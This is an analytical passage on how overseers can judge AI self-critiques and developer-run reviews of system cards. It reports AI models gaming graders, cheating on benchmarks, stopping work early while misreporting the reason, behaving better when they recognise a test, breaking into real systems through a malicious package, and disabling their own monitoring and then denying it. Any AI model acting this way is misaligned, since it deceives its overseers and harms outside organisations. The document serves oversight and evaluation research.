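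*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* credits Anthropic with printing these remarks in full. But it objects that the company is turning judgements that once called for independence into routine steps, when it could have paused to recalibrate its tests.

### Opus 4.8 and the missing test

During training, Opus 4.8 speculated about graders more than its predecessors had. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, it considered how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic called this the most concerning trend in the model's training, but concluded that it had not made the model's outward behaviour worse.

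Mythos Preview judged the draft broadly accurate but recommended a caveat to this conclusion. No evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, where a model behaves well during training in order to score well. Finding no bad behaviour is weaker evidence when no test was designed to reveal it. The draft read more as if evaluators had looked for training-gaming and found none, when the search had been incomplete.

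Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle, although evidence from inside the model suggested that it was aware of taking a shortcut. Mythos Preview, the reviewer, also asked the authors to connect that evidence more clearly with feedback from users. It further asked them to confirm that they had based a claim about late training on a check of the version they were about to release.

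Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming, but its reply did not mention the other two criticisms. The published list of key findings still states that the trend did not lead to more unwanted behaviour, without the reviewer's caveat. The published feedback still lists early stopping alongside excessive hesitation, without mentioning the evidence of a shortcut.

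The next card, for Mythos 5, went further on both subjects. Anthropic measured in more detail how the model reasoned about graders. This reasoning affected some behaviour, such as how much the model stressed that it was following instructions, but had no significant effect on more serious traits. Anthropic also found cases in which Mythos 5 stopped early and internally attributed this to fatigue or a limited text budget, without telling the user.

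The review may not have prompted this work, because speculation about graders was already the staff's main concern. But it gave readers a public list of gaps to check the next card against.

### Fable 5.1 and the choice of what to report

In September 2026, Mythos 5 reviewed the assessment of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It compared the draft with reports from training runs, internal incident reports and the authors' working discussions. The figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data, including a comparison that staff had corrected after finding a bug in a test. It had reservations about selection, and Anthropic answered each one.

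The card describes an incident in which the model read files outside its test environment. Staff had grouped this incident with two observations of similar behaviour, which the card covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it could not describe those two without third-party approval, and that neither was as concerning as the reported incident. The need for approval is a legitimate reason to withhold details, but readers cannot check whether the two observations were less concerning.

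Mythos 5 also noticed that the draft omitted a borderline audit result about sensitive content, which changes to Anthropic's products had since addressed. Anthropic answered that the result was small enough to be noise. That is a sensible rule for a single result, but several results that each look like noise may together point to one problem, as with the withheld items in *Kyles*.

The last reservation was that the list of blind spots in Anthropic's behavioural audit omitted some gaps that staff had identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that the main internal discussion concerned behaviours too rare to measure well with any feasible number of tests, which it regarded as an inherent limit of such tests rather than a temporary blind spot. This explains why the gap remains, but permanent gaps are the most important ones to list for readers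 who want to know what the audit cannot detect.

The review's one clear benefit was that readers learned two more observations existed, though not what had happened. The schedule of unused material in English criminal cases similarly tells the defence what other material exists.

### A copied review and a mistaken identity

Anthropic discovered a flaw while preparing the Opus 4.8 card. Mythos Preview found information about its own review of Opus 4.7 and, by default, produced a very similar review instead of working from scratch. Anthropic therefore added a note in which it asked the reviewer not to read or rely on discussion of earlier reviews, and named specific places where it might find such "spoilers". Anthropic used the same kind of note for the next four reviews.

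A copied review is dangerous because it looks like a fresh approval. Readers who see similar verdicts on two models might think the verdicts support each other, even though the second involved little new work. Copying could also hide what was new about the later model, such as Opus 4.8's growing interest in graders.

Telling a reviewer to avoid earlier verdicts is a weaker safeguard than blocking access to them, because the reviewer has to recognise a verdict before it can avoid it. The later Claude reviews raise different points about each model, so they are at least not simple copies. An overseer who sets up a similar review should remove the earlier verdicts from the material if possible, and compare each new review with the old ones before accepting it.

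Mythos Preview also mistakenly wrote its review of the Mythos 5 card as if it were the model under assessment, referring to "my alignment properties". Anthropic corrected this in a caption. Anthropic also remarked that the review was slightly warmer than seemed justified by the list of candidate concerns Mythos Preview had supplied with it.

Self-attribution bias may not explain the review's warmth, because Khullar and colleagues found that naming a model as the author has little effect when the work does not appear as the model's own earlier message. A single review cannot establish the cause. Whatever it is, Anthropic could compare the review with the longer list, while readers of the card have only the review.

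### How the procedure compares with the legal duties

The prompt's questions are about "material" misrepresentations and "important" concerns, so the reviewer has to decide what is important, as a prosecutor does under *Bagley*. The reviewers have interpreted these words broadly, and Mythos 5 even mentioned a result that could have been noise. But each published review is at most a few hundred words long. Publishing the full list of candidate concerns, with any sensitive entries described in general terms, would bring the procedure closer to the low threshold in Rule 3.8(d).

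Anthropic has also narrowed the question during a review. Anthropic discloses that after Mythos Preview wrote its first review of the Sonnet 5 card, someone had a brief conversation with it about what the alignment section was meant to cover, and it revised its opinion. The reviewer had first noted that the section omitted two regressions in how Sonnet 5 follows guidelines for messages to suicidal users, a subject Anthropic treats as outside the section's scope. The reviewer had also raised a concern that the draft gave too little attention to unprompted leaks of confidential information, but after investigating further it concluded that such leaks had not become more common overall than in previous models.

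Each change may have been justified. Leaving the regressions out of the alignment section is reasonable if they appear in the card's separate section on suicide and self-harm, and a critic should be free to withdraw a mistaken objection. The weakness is that the developer guided the revision of a review of its own draft, whereas under *Brink's Mat* the court makes such decisions. Anthropic reduced the problem by describing the dropped concerns. An overseer who discusses a draft critique with the model should likewise keep the versions from before and after the discussion.

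The reviewer's access to internal records is the best part of the procedure. The Claude reviewer can start with the staff's discussions and look for concerns that never reached the draft, whereas the FBI's Woods Procedures checked only the statements in an application. It can also notice when the public wording is milder than what researchers wrote to each other, as it did for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5.

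Slack shows only what people discussed, however, so a fault that nobody noticed leaves no trace there. Anthropic acknowledges in the Fable 5.1 card that outside evaluators had caught recent incidents that its own evaluations missed. The reviewer also sees "many" channels but not all. If staff came to expect these reviews, they could move awkward discussions elsewhere, although the cards give no sign that anyone has.

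The published reviews describe the search only in general terms and do not list which channels the reviewer opened or left unread. Anthropic could easily add a signed statement describing the search.

The three permitted exclusions differ in how much they could hide. Withholding details that would help someone misuse a model protects the public, and describing them in general terms instead usually loses little. Commercial secrecy is harder to judge from outside. In the Mythos 5 review, Mythos Preview reported finding no exaggeration of the model's safety in the passages affected by secrecy, but only "where I could check".

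The exclusion for unsubstantiated claims needs the most care, because early evidence of a fault is often weak. Rule 3.8(d) has no such exclusion, but a developer has a better reason for caution than a prosecutor, because it publishes to the world and a false alarm could mislead readers. The developer could still publish its suspicions if it labelled them as suspicions.

Anthropic chooses the reviewer, writes the question and decides whether to print the answer, which is more control than any party to an English hearing has. The reviewer cannot publish its answer itself or stop Anthropic from using a shortened version. Anthropic has published awkward comments from reviewers, which suggests that it has not used this power to suppress mild criticism, but no review has yet been severe enough to show what it would do with harsher criticism.

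Anthropic also normally has the last word. Its point-by-point answer about Fable 5.1 was the most useful of its replies because it let readers judge each reason. Its other replies were shorter and usually called the review "broadly reasonable". None of the published exchanges includes the reviewer's response to Anthropic's answer, so the claim that the two unreported observations were less concerning went unchallenged. Letting the reviewer respond would take little extra work, as it may already have read the internal discussion of both observations.

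It is also hard to see what the reviews changed. The review of Opus 5 ends, "We made revisions in response to this review." Mythos 5 wrote that sentence as if it were Anthropic, though a reviewer would not ordinarily know what happened after it finished. Anthropic does not list the revisions alongside the review.

Later cards provide better evidence. Mythos 5 had recommended that Anthropic acknowledge its limited testing of models that work with other agents. Anthropic answered that it planned to include such settings in future. Testing was still limited when the Fable 5.1 card came out, but Anthropic acknowledged this in the card, describing its audit's coverage of multi-agent scenarios as relatively thin.

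### Reviewers that may share assumptions

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that the evaluators in that card came largely from one model family. They may agree because they share assumptions, not because they are right. The essay concludes that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

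The objection also applies to the final review, where the reviewer can be the same model that scored the behaviour, not just one from the same family. For the Opus 5 card, AI investigators put Opus 5 through about 3,200 simulated sessions, and Mythos 5 scored its behaviour. Mythos 5 then reviewed the draft that relied on those scores. If it had missed a fault while scoring, it would have had little reason to notice that the draft left it out.

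The procedure partly addresses the objection. The reviewer is never the model under assessment, so it has no actions of its own to defend. Neither of the two reviewers showed clear leniency when Anthropic tested how they grade transcripts attributed to Claude. Most importantly, the reviewer compares the draft with what people wrote, so it can see a researcher's concern even if no Claude model would have thought of it.

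This protection weakens when people rely on Claude models for their own view of the evidence. In the Opus 5 assessment, Anthropic read summaries that Opus 4.8 had helped produce, covering roughly 1.5 million training episodes. Various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims. If all those models overlooked the same kind of fault, the staff might never have discussed it on Slack, and the reviewer would have found nothing about it to compare with the draft.

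A reviewer model from another developer would have different training, but Anthropic would have to show its internal messages to a competitor's model. The gain might also be modest, as the correlated errors reported in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* suggest.

People from outside the company are a stronger check on assumptions that AI models share. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) published reviews by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. An outside organisation can refuse to endorse a report and has its own reputation to protect, but a Claude reviewer can probably read far more internal discussion in the time available. The two kinds of review would work well together if the outsiders received the Claude reviewer's full list of concerns before writing their opinion.

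OpenAI's uses of same-family review are only loosely comparable, because CriticGPT and the AI judges in Sheahan's work examined what a model had done, not whether the developer's report on that model was complete.

### The reviewer's unknown error rate

Anthropic gives no error rate for the reviewer with any of the reviews from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1, though the cards do record individual errors. Mythos Preview copied an earlier review, mistook itself for Mythos 5, and raised a concern about Sonnet 5 that it later withdrew. The cards include only errors that someone noticed and Anthropic chose to mention, so they cannot show how often a reviewer misses a serious omission.

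Anthropic could measure this by deleting a different serious concern from each of 20 copies of a finished draft, then giving each copy to the reviewer in a separate session with the usual access to Slack. The test would work only if each deleted concern appeared in the internal discussions and the reviewer couldn't see the complete draft. Giving the reviewer some unaltered copies as well would show how often it objects without good reason. If it noticed 18 of the 20 omissions, its true detection rate would probably be between about 68% and 99%, which is imprecise but much better than having no estimate.

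The test should score the reviewer's private list and its published opinion separately. Suppose the list contained 18 of 20 deleted concerns and the opinion only 9. The reviewer would be good at finding omissions but poor at reporting them publicly, and Anthropic could fix much of that by publishing the list. If the list contained only 9, publishing it would not help with the other 11, and Anthropic would need to use a different reviewer or give this one better access to its records.

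## Look for what the critique leaves out

Deleting known concerns from a draft critique would show how often a reviewer misses an omission. But an overseer who receives an ordinary self-critique has no list of the concerns it should contain, and rereading it will rarely reveal what is missing. The overseer can instead plant faults and count how many appear in the critique, compare two independent reviews, or check the critique against records the model cannot edit.

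### Plant faults and count the reports

Suppose that an overseer plants 60 seeded flaws in an agent's work and the agent's critiques report all 60. The agent may still omit such flaws sometimes, but probably not often. If it omitted 5% of them, the chance of a perfect score would be

*0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046*

A higher omission rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so the overseer can be 95% confident that the omission rate for such flaws is below about 5%. For other perfect scores, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of flaws.

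| Seeded flaws | Omitted from the critiques | With 95% confidence, the omission rate is below about |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 3 | 12% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

The limit applies only to flaws like the planted ones. A perfect score on 60 disabled tests is almost no evidence of how the agent would report lost customer records, and an agent that notices one disabled test will probably notice the other 59. The overseer should plant many kinds of flaws and decide beforehand what counts as reporting one. For example, if the agent switched off three payment tests, "Some tests may need attention" should not count.

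When a critique omits a seeded flaw, the overseer can show the model the relevant lines in a new conversation and ask what is wrong with them. If the model still doesn't identify the flaw, it probably can't recognize it. If it identifies the flaw at once, leniency or withholding becomes a more likely explanation for the omission, although pointing to the right lines also makes the flaw easier to see.

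An agent has less reason to excuse a flaw that somebody added after it finished, because the mistake isn't its own. The overseer can get closer to real self-critique by designing a task in which the agent can easily make a mistake itself. For example, a practice database could reject 40 records and report this only in its log. If the agent doesn't read the log, it will overlook the rejected records, and the overseer can see whether its critique reports that they are missing.

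### When a model recognises the test

Seeded flaws measure how a model normally behaves only if the model treats them as ordinary work. When peralice tested Claude models on forbidden shortcuts in November 2026, some runs began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

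The result comes from one environment, and peralice chose the line because it seemed the most telling of several changes in earlier work. Other wording might have a smaller effect. But the same model also cheated on a programming benchmark that had a weak grader and was not designed as a trap, so its good behaviour in obvious traps was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

An invented example shows what this could do to a count of seeded flaws. Suppose a model reports 99% of faults when it recognises a test and 70% in ordinary work. If it recognises every seeded flaw as a test, its chance of reporting all 60 is

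*0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55*

More than half the time, the overseer would see a perfect score and estimate that the omission rate is below 5%, when the rate in ordinary work is 30%.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's recognition that it is being tested distorts assessments of real models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, and a judge then scored how closely signs of recognising a test were connected to what the model did. In 43% of transcripts, the score indicated that recognition had shaped a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or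 worse, or by how much.

According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted its tests could provide much evidence without substantial further experiments.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a distortion in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true objective moved its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false objective moved them substantially in the other.

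According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, Google DeepMind similarly found that Gemini behaved less ethically when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise. A model trying to solve a puzzle may treat a forbidden shortcut as the intended solution.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The line that changed Fable 5.2's conduct revealed both that it was being tested and that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is an objective. Hsu and Arnesen would expect stating the objective to have an effect. The disagreement is mainly about how often models guess the objective correctly in practice, which probably varies between models and tests. A model that has just been asked to list its faults can easily guess the objective of a test that uses a seeded flaw.

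None of these experiments measured what self-critiques omit, so an overseer should compare how often the model reports seeded flaws and natural ones. If it reports 58 of 60 seeded flaws but only 9 of the 20 real mistakes that independent tests later expose, the seeded result overstates how complete the critique is. The real mistakes may be harder to notice. To test this, the overseer can give the model the work containing them in a new conversation. If it finds most of them there, a better explanation is that it recognised the seeded flaws as planted or was lenient towards its own mistakes.

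Realistic flaws are harder to recognise. OpenAI built safety tests for long-running agents from failures it had observed in use, and an overseer can use an agent's past mistakes in the same way. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes tests that begin with real conversations, with identifying details removed. Both methods preserve the untidiness of ordinary work, which invented exercises often lack.

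The overseer should also remove clues from the surrounding material, such as an edit history that shows someone changed a single line the night before the review. Reusing old flaws is risky if the model may have trained on them. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR found Opus 4.6 behaved deceptively on reworded versions of a published test but not on the original wording.

The list of planted flaws must be stored where the model can't access it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. An agent with access to a company's whole file system might find an unencrypted list much more easily.

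### Estimate what two reviewers both missed

Comparing two reviews requires no planted flaws, so there is no test for the model to recognise. Two reviewers examine the same work without seeing each other's findings, and someone then removes the false alarms. If reviewer A found 12 real faults and reviewer B found 15, with 6 on both lists, together they found 12 + 15 − 6 = 21 different faults.

B found 6 of A's 12 faults, or half. If B also found half of all the faults in the work, then B's 15 are half of the total, which is

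*12 × 15 ÷ 6 = 30*

The reviewers found 21, so an estimated 9 remain unseen. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch.

One of the two reviews can be the model's own critique. If A is the model, its critique contains 12 of an estimated 30 faults. B found 9 of the other 18, and neither found the remaining 9. An overseer who only added B's findings to the critique would still miss nearly a third of the faults.

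The estimate is rough when the lists are short. If the reviewers' lists had 4 faults in common instead of 6, the estimate would be 45, and with 8 in common it would be about 22. A person must also decide whether "some records missing" and "340 customers rejected" describe the same fault, and a couple of these decisions could change the result considerably.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the work contains another 20 faults that neither reviewer can notice. Their lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 30 when the true total was 50. Faults that are easy for everyone to find also lower the estimate, because they increase the overlap, even if every fault is detectable.

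Two sessions of the same model are a poor choice of reviewers because Song found that their findings overlap more than those of different models. If two similar reviewers found 12 and 15 faults, with 10 in common, the estimated total would be 18. They would have found 17 of these between them, so the overseer might conclude that only one fault remained. A person and a model from another developer would make a better pair.

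Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one reviewer looks mainly for security faults and the other for lost data, they will share few findings even if each is thorough. False alarms left on the lists also raise the estimate, because two reviewers seldom invent the same fault. Both reviewers should have the same instructions and records, and the overseer should treat the estimate as a lower limit when the reviewers are likely to share blind spots.

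### Check records that the model cannot edit

The most direct way to find omissions is to go through the records and check whether the critique mentions each adverse event. The FBI's Woods Procedures work in the other direction, starting with the written statements. Starting with the records works only if the model can't change them. A company can send an agent's commands to a log on a separate computer that the agent can't write to. It can also count events using records from other systems, such as a bank's list of payments. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had weakened its own monitoring and then falsely denied it.

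Simple totals can expose an omission before anyone knows its cause. In an invented case, an old database holds 12,000 customer records. The agent's critique states that it copied 11,660 of them and that the new database rejected 300. The overseer subtracts both numbers from the total:

*12,000 − 11,660 − 300 = 40*

The critique does not account for 40 customers, so the overseer knows what to ask about next.

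For events without a natural total, someone can read a random sample of the log. Suppose a person reads 100 of a log's 2,000 entries and finds eight that record something adverse, two of which the critique omits. The sample is a twentieth of the log, so the best estimate is 2 × 20 = 40 omitted adverse entries. With only two in the sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 5 to 140, but the critique is incomplete even at the lower figure.

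A random sample is likely to miss a single disastrous event. If one of 2,000 entries records the deletion of all the backups, a sample of 100 has a 5% chance of including it. So the overseer also needs to search specifically for commands that delete data, change permissions, switch off tests or contact outside systems. If software finds 14 such commands and the critique explains 11, a person can examine the other three in a few minutes.

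The overseer should check that the log is complete, for instance by comparing its number of sessions with the number on the bill for computing time. Anthropic discovered in 2026 that a careful search of the wrong records can miss everything important.

### What Anthropic's searches found and missed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises that one outside partner had built. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

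In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public collection of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target.

Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts, the full records of what models wrote and did.

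| Search | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original search, disclosed on 30 July | About 141,000 transcripts | 3 incidents |
| Follow-up in August | Transcripts that the original search had missed | 1 more, from January 2026 |
| Wider search | About 481 million transcripts | The same 4, and no others as severe |

The original search used AI agents to find the relevant material and missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap while assembling records to share with METR. The outside review exposed this omission before the reviewers had reported anything, because someone had to prepare a complete set of evidence for them.

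For the wider search, software first filtered 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that remained, more than most organisations could pay people to read. The search found no further serious incidents. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends on how often the method misses such incidents.

Finding the four known incidents again is a small seeded-flaw test. By the same arithmetic, four successes out of four would rule out only omission rates above about 53%. Even that limit is too optimistic, because the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like. Planting a few dozen realistic incidents of other kinds among the transcripts would have given a much better estimate of the omission rate.

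The incidents also show why a reviewer should not rely on a model's explanation of its own behaviour. In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when researchers showed them the same system responses one at a time, without the earlier history.

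Anthropic found a similar mistake when it tested new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A reviewer that first saw only the commands and the systems' replies would have had a better chance of catching it.

Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when questioned afterwards. It admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Its admissions may therefore depend on who it expects to read them.

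The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found another set of cases when it tested Mythos 5 on a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings in August and Anthropic published its assessment in October, so Anthropic did not control whether the public heard about the cases.

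### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A reviewer may find an omission and still have a reason not to report it. The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits that the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They published it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

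Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to have a private firm audit them every year. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution could lose the client. Economists randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new rules and kept the other 240 under the existing ones.

The new rules made several changes together:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
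- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges revisited a random selection of factories and repeated some of the auditors' measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. For particulate matter, a form of air pollution, they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

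Factories under the new rules also cut their emissions by a modest average of about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator could punish factories, particularly those far above the limit.

The experiment can't fully separate the effect of each change, because the factories received them as a package. An overseer should therefore be cautious about adopting only the cheapest one.

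Random assignment carries over most easily. A team that wants to release an agent should not choose which model or person reviews it, because the team could try several reviewers and keep the most lenient one. Someone outside the team can instead draw the reviewer at random from an approved pool. The pool must include reviewers from different developers, because if all the models in it share a blind spot, choosing among them at random will not reveal it.

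A central fund that the product team does not control could pay human and company reviewers the same fee whatever they find. A model does not need a fee, but it can have an incentive to please the team whose work it reviews if its developer trains it on that team's ratings. The team should have no say in the reviewer's reward.

Back-checks are worth copying for both human and AI reviewers. If one reviewer examines 200 critiques, another can re-examine 20 of them from the original records, without saying in advance which ones. In Gujarat, a technician could measure the smoke again. No similar instrument can detect a software fault that a critique leaves out, so the back-checker needs independent tests and some deliberately planted flaws as a reliable standard.

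Rewarding accuracy carries over only when the standard for judging it is good. If the back-checker misses the same faults as the reviewer, the scheme will reward the reviewer for agreeing with another mistaken reviewer. The scheme should also penalise false alarms, or a reviewer could increase its reward by reporting every suspicion as a fact.

### Outside examiners and the right to publish

Outside examiners can help only if they can see the records and report what they find. OpenAI has written that outside examiners generally cannot see real conversations with users because those are private, even though they are often the most informative evidence. Developers have recently begun to give selected outsiders more access, with varying limits on what they may publish.

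Anthropic tried a limited version of this with its 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. It removed some text from the public version, but let METR and its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team read everything it had removed and asked both to comment on whether the removals were appropriate. Readers knew that an outside group, METR, had seen the missing passages.

The terms of METR's later work varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the conclusions did not change during its checks. Readers of a favourable review produced under such terms still have to wonder whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

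Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement on 15 October, which gives a team from METR employee-like access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the six members received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its right to veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customers' data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

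OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Transluce builds tools for studying AI behaviour, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models.

| Arrangement | What the examiners can see | The developer's rights over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, review of the misalignment section of the August risk report | The internal report | Veto or remove any part |
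| Anthropic and METR, terms announced in October | Roughly what the company's own risk staff can see | No veto; can remove information in narrow categories |
| OpenAI and its four assessors, November | Material within a scope agreed with each assessor | Can remove confidential information and request a delay |

An early test of these rights came on 5 November, when METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the study, not only the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

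METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that they depended on removed evidence, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know which important evidence is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR also used its freedom to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR reached this view after seeing a private version of the report and extensive internal data, which a critic outside the company would not have had.

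Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that its access depends on Anthropic's consent, and that its people have close social ties to AI companies. METR itself has disclosed such ties, and has said that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. SE Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

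Payment is a weaker objection in this case. Under Anthropic's standard, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money for the November study, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. But Anthropic chose the examiner, and an examiner that wants to keep rare access may hesitate to offend the company that grants it. The Gujarat experiment removed the same pressure by not letting the factories choose their examiners.

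The staffing concern is also reasonable. The November study took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews. A team of that size can investigate selected questions well, but it cannot read millions of transcripts without AI help. If it uses Claude to search Anthropic's records, it may miss what Claude misses, so it should plant test flaws of its own and run some searches with another developer's model.

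Two of OpenAI's four assessors could provide something closer to a back-check by examining the same records separately. They could then compare their findings to estimate how many faults both had missed. OpenAI would need to give them overlapping scopes and let both publish their lists of faults before either saw the other's.

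## Decide how much weight the critique deserves

An overseer can use seeded flaws, second reviews and outside examiners to learn how reliable a critic usually is, but they still have to decide how much a particular critique should change their mind. That depends on whether the critique is an admission or a clean report, meaning one that lists no serious fault.

### What an admission and a clean report are worth

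As an invented example, suppose that 10% of an agent's finished tasks contain a serious fault. The agent's critiques report 60% of those faults and raise a false alarm in 5% of the tasks without one. Of 1,000 tasks, 100 have a serious fault, and the critiques report 60 of them. The other 900 produce 45 false alarms.

An overseer who reads an admission is therefore looking at one of 105 flagged tasks, 60 of which really are faulty. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, expresses the same calculation:

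*(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.06 ÷ 0.105 ≈ 57%*

For a clean report, the chance that the task still has a serious fault is

*(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.04 ÷ 0.895 ≈ 4.5%*

An admission raises the overseer's estimated chance that the task is faulty from 10% to 57%, while a clean report lowers it only to 4.5%. A faulty task is 12 times as likely as a sound one to produce an admission (60% against 5%), but it is still a little under half as likely to produce a clean report (40% against 95%), so a clean report is much weaker evidence.

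Now compare a reticent critic that reports only 10% of serious faults and raises false alarms just as often.

| | Reports 60% of serious faults | Reports 10% of serious faults |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged, out of 1,000 | 105 | 55 |
| Chance of a serious fault after an admission | 57% | 18% |
| Chance of a serious fault after a clean report | 4.5% | 9.5% |

A clean report from the reticent critic is almost worthless, because the chance of a serious fault was 10% before anyone read it.

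In ordinary use the two critics may look the same. Over 20 tasks, the better critic would flag about two and the reticent one about one, and either could easily flag none. Their clean reports would usually be right, 95.5% of the time for one and 90.5% for the other, because most of the tasks were sound to begin with. An engineer could work with the reticent critic for months, notice that its clean reports hold up nine times in ten, and wrongly conclude that it is good at finding flaws. Testing both critics on known flaws shows the difference much faster. Out of 20 seeded flaws, the better critic would report about 12 and the reticent one about two.

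The starting chance matters as much as the critic. The agents that Luo and colleagues studied caught errors about as often as the better critic here, yet nearly half the solutions they passed were wrong. This implies that roughly two-thirds of their first solutions were wrong. An overseer should estimate the starting chance from tasks of similar difficulty, because the agent's general reputation may come from much easier work.

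### Why people believe admissions

People tend to believe someone who admits a fault because the admission seems to go against the speaker's interests. American courts have made this intuition a rule of evidence, and judges have had to work out where it fails.

An AI system's critique of itself carries the same dangers as hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Courts normally exclude hearsay. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) lists four dangers: the speaker may have lied, misperceived the events or misremembered them, or listeners may have misunderstood the words. In court, an oath and cross-examination reduce these dangers. In a self-critique, the model may likewise withhold information, misread a log, lose the early steps of a long task from its context, or write something ambiguous.

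The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* includes an exception for statements against interest. A court can admit a statement by someone who is unavailable to testify if it was so likely to harm their finances or legal claims, or expose them to liability, that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In a criminal case, a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability also needs "corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate its trustworthiness".

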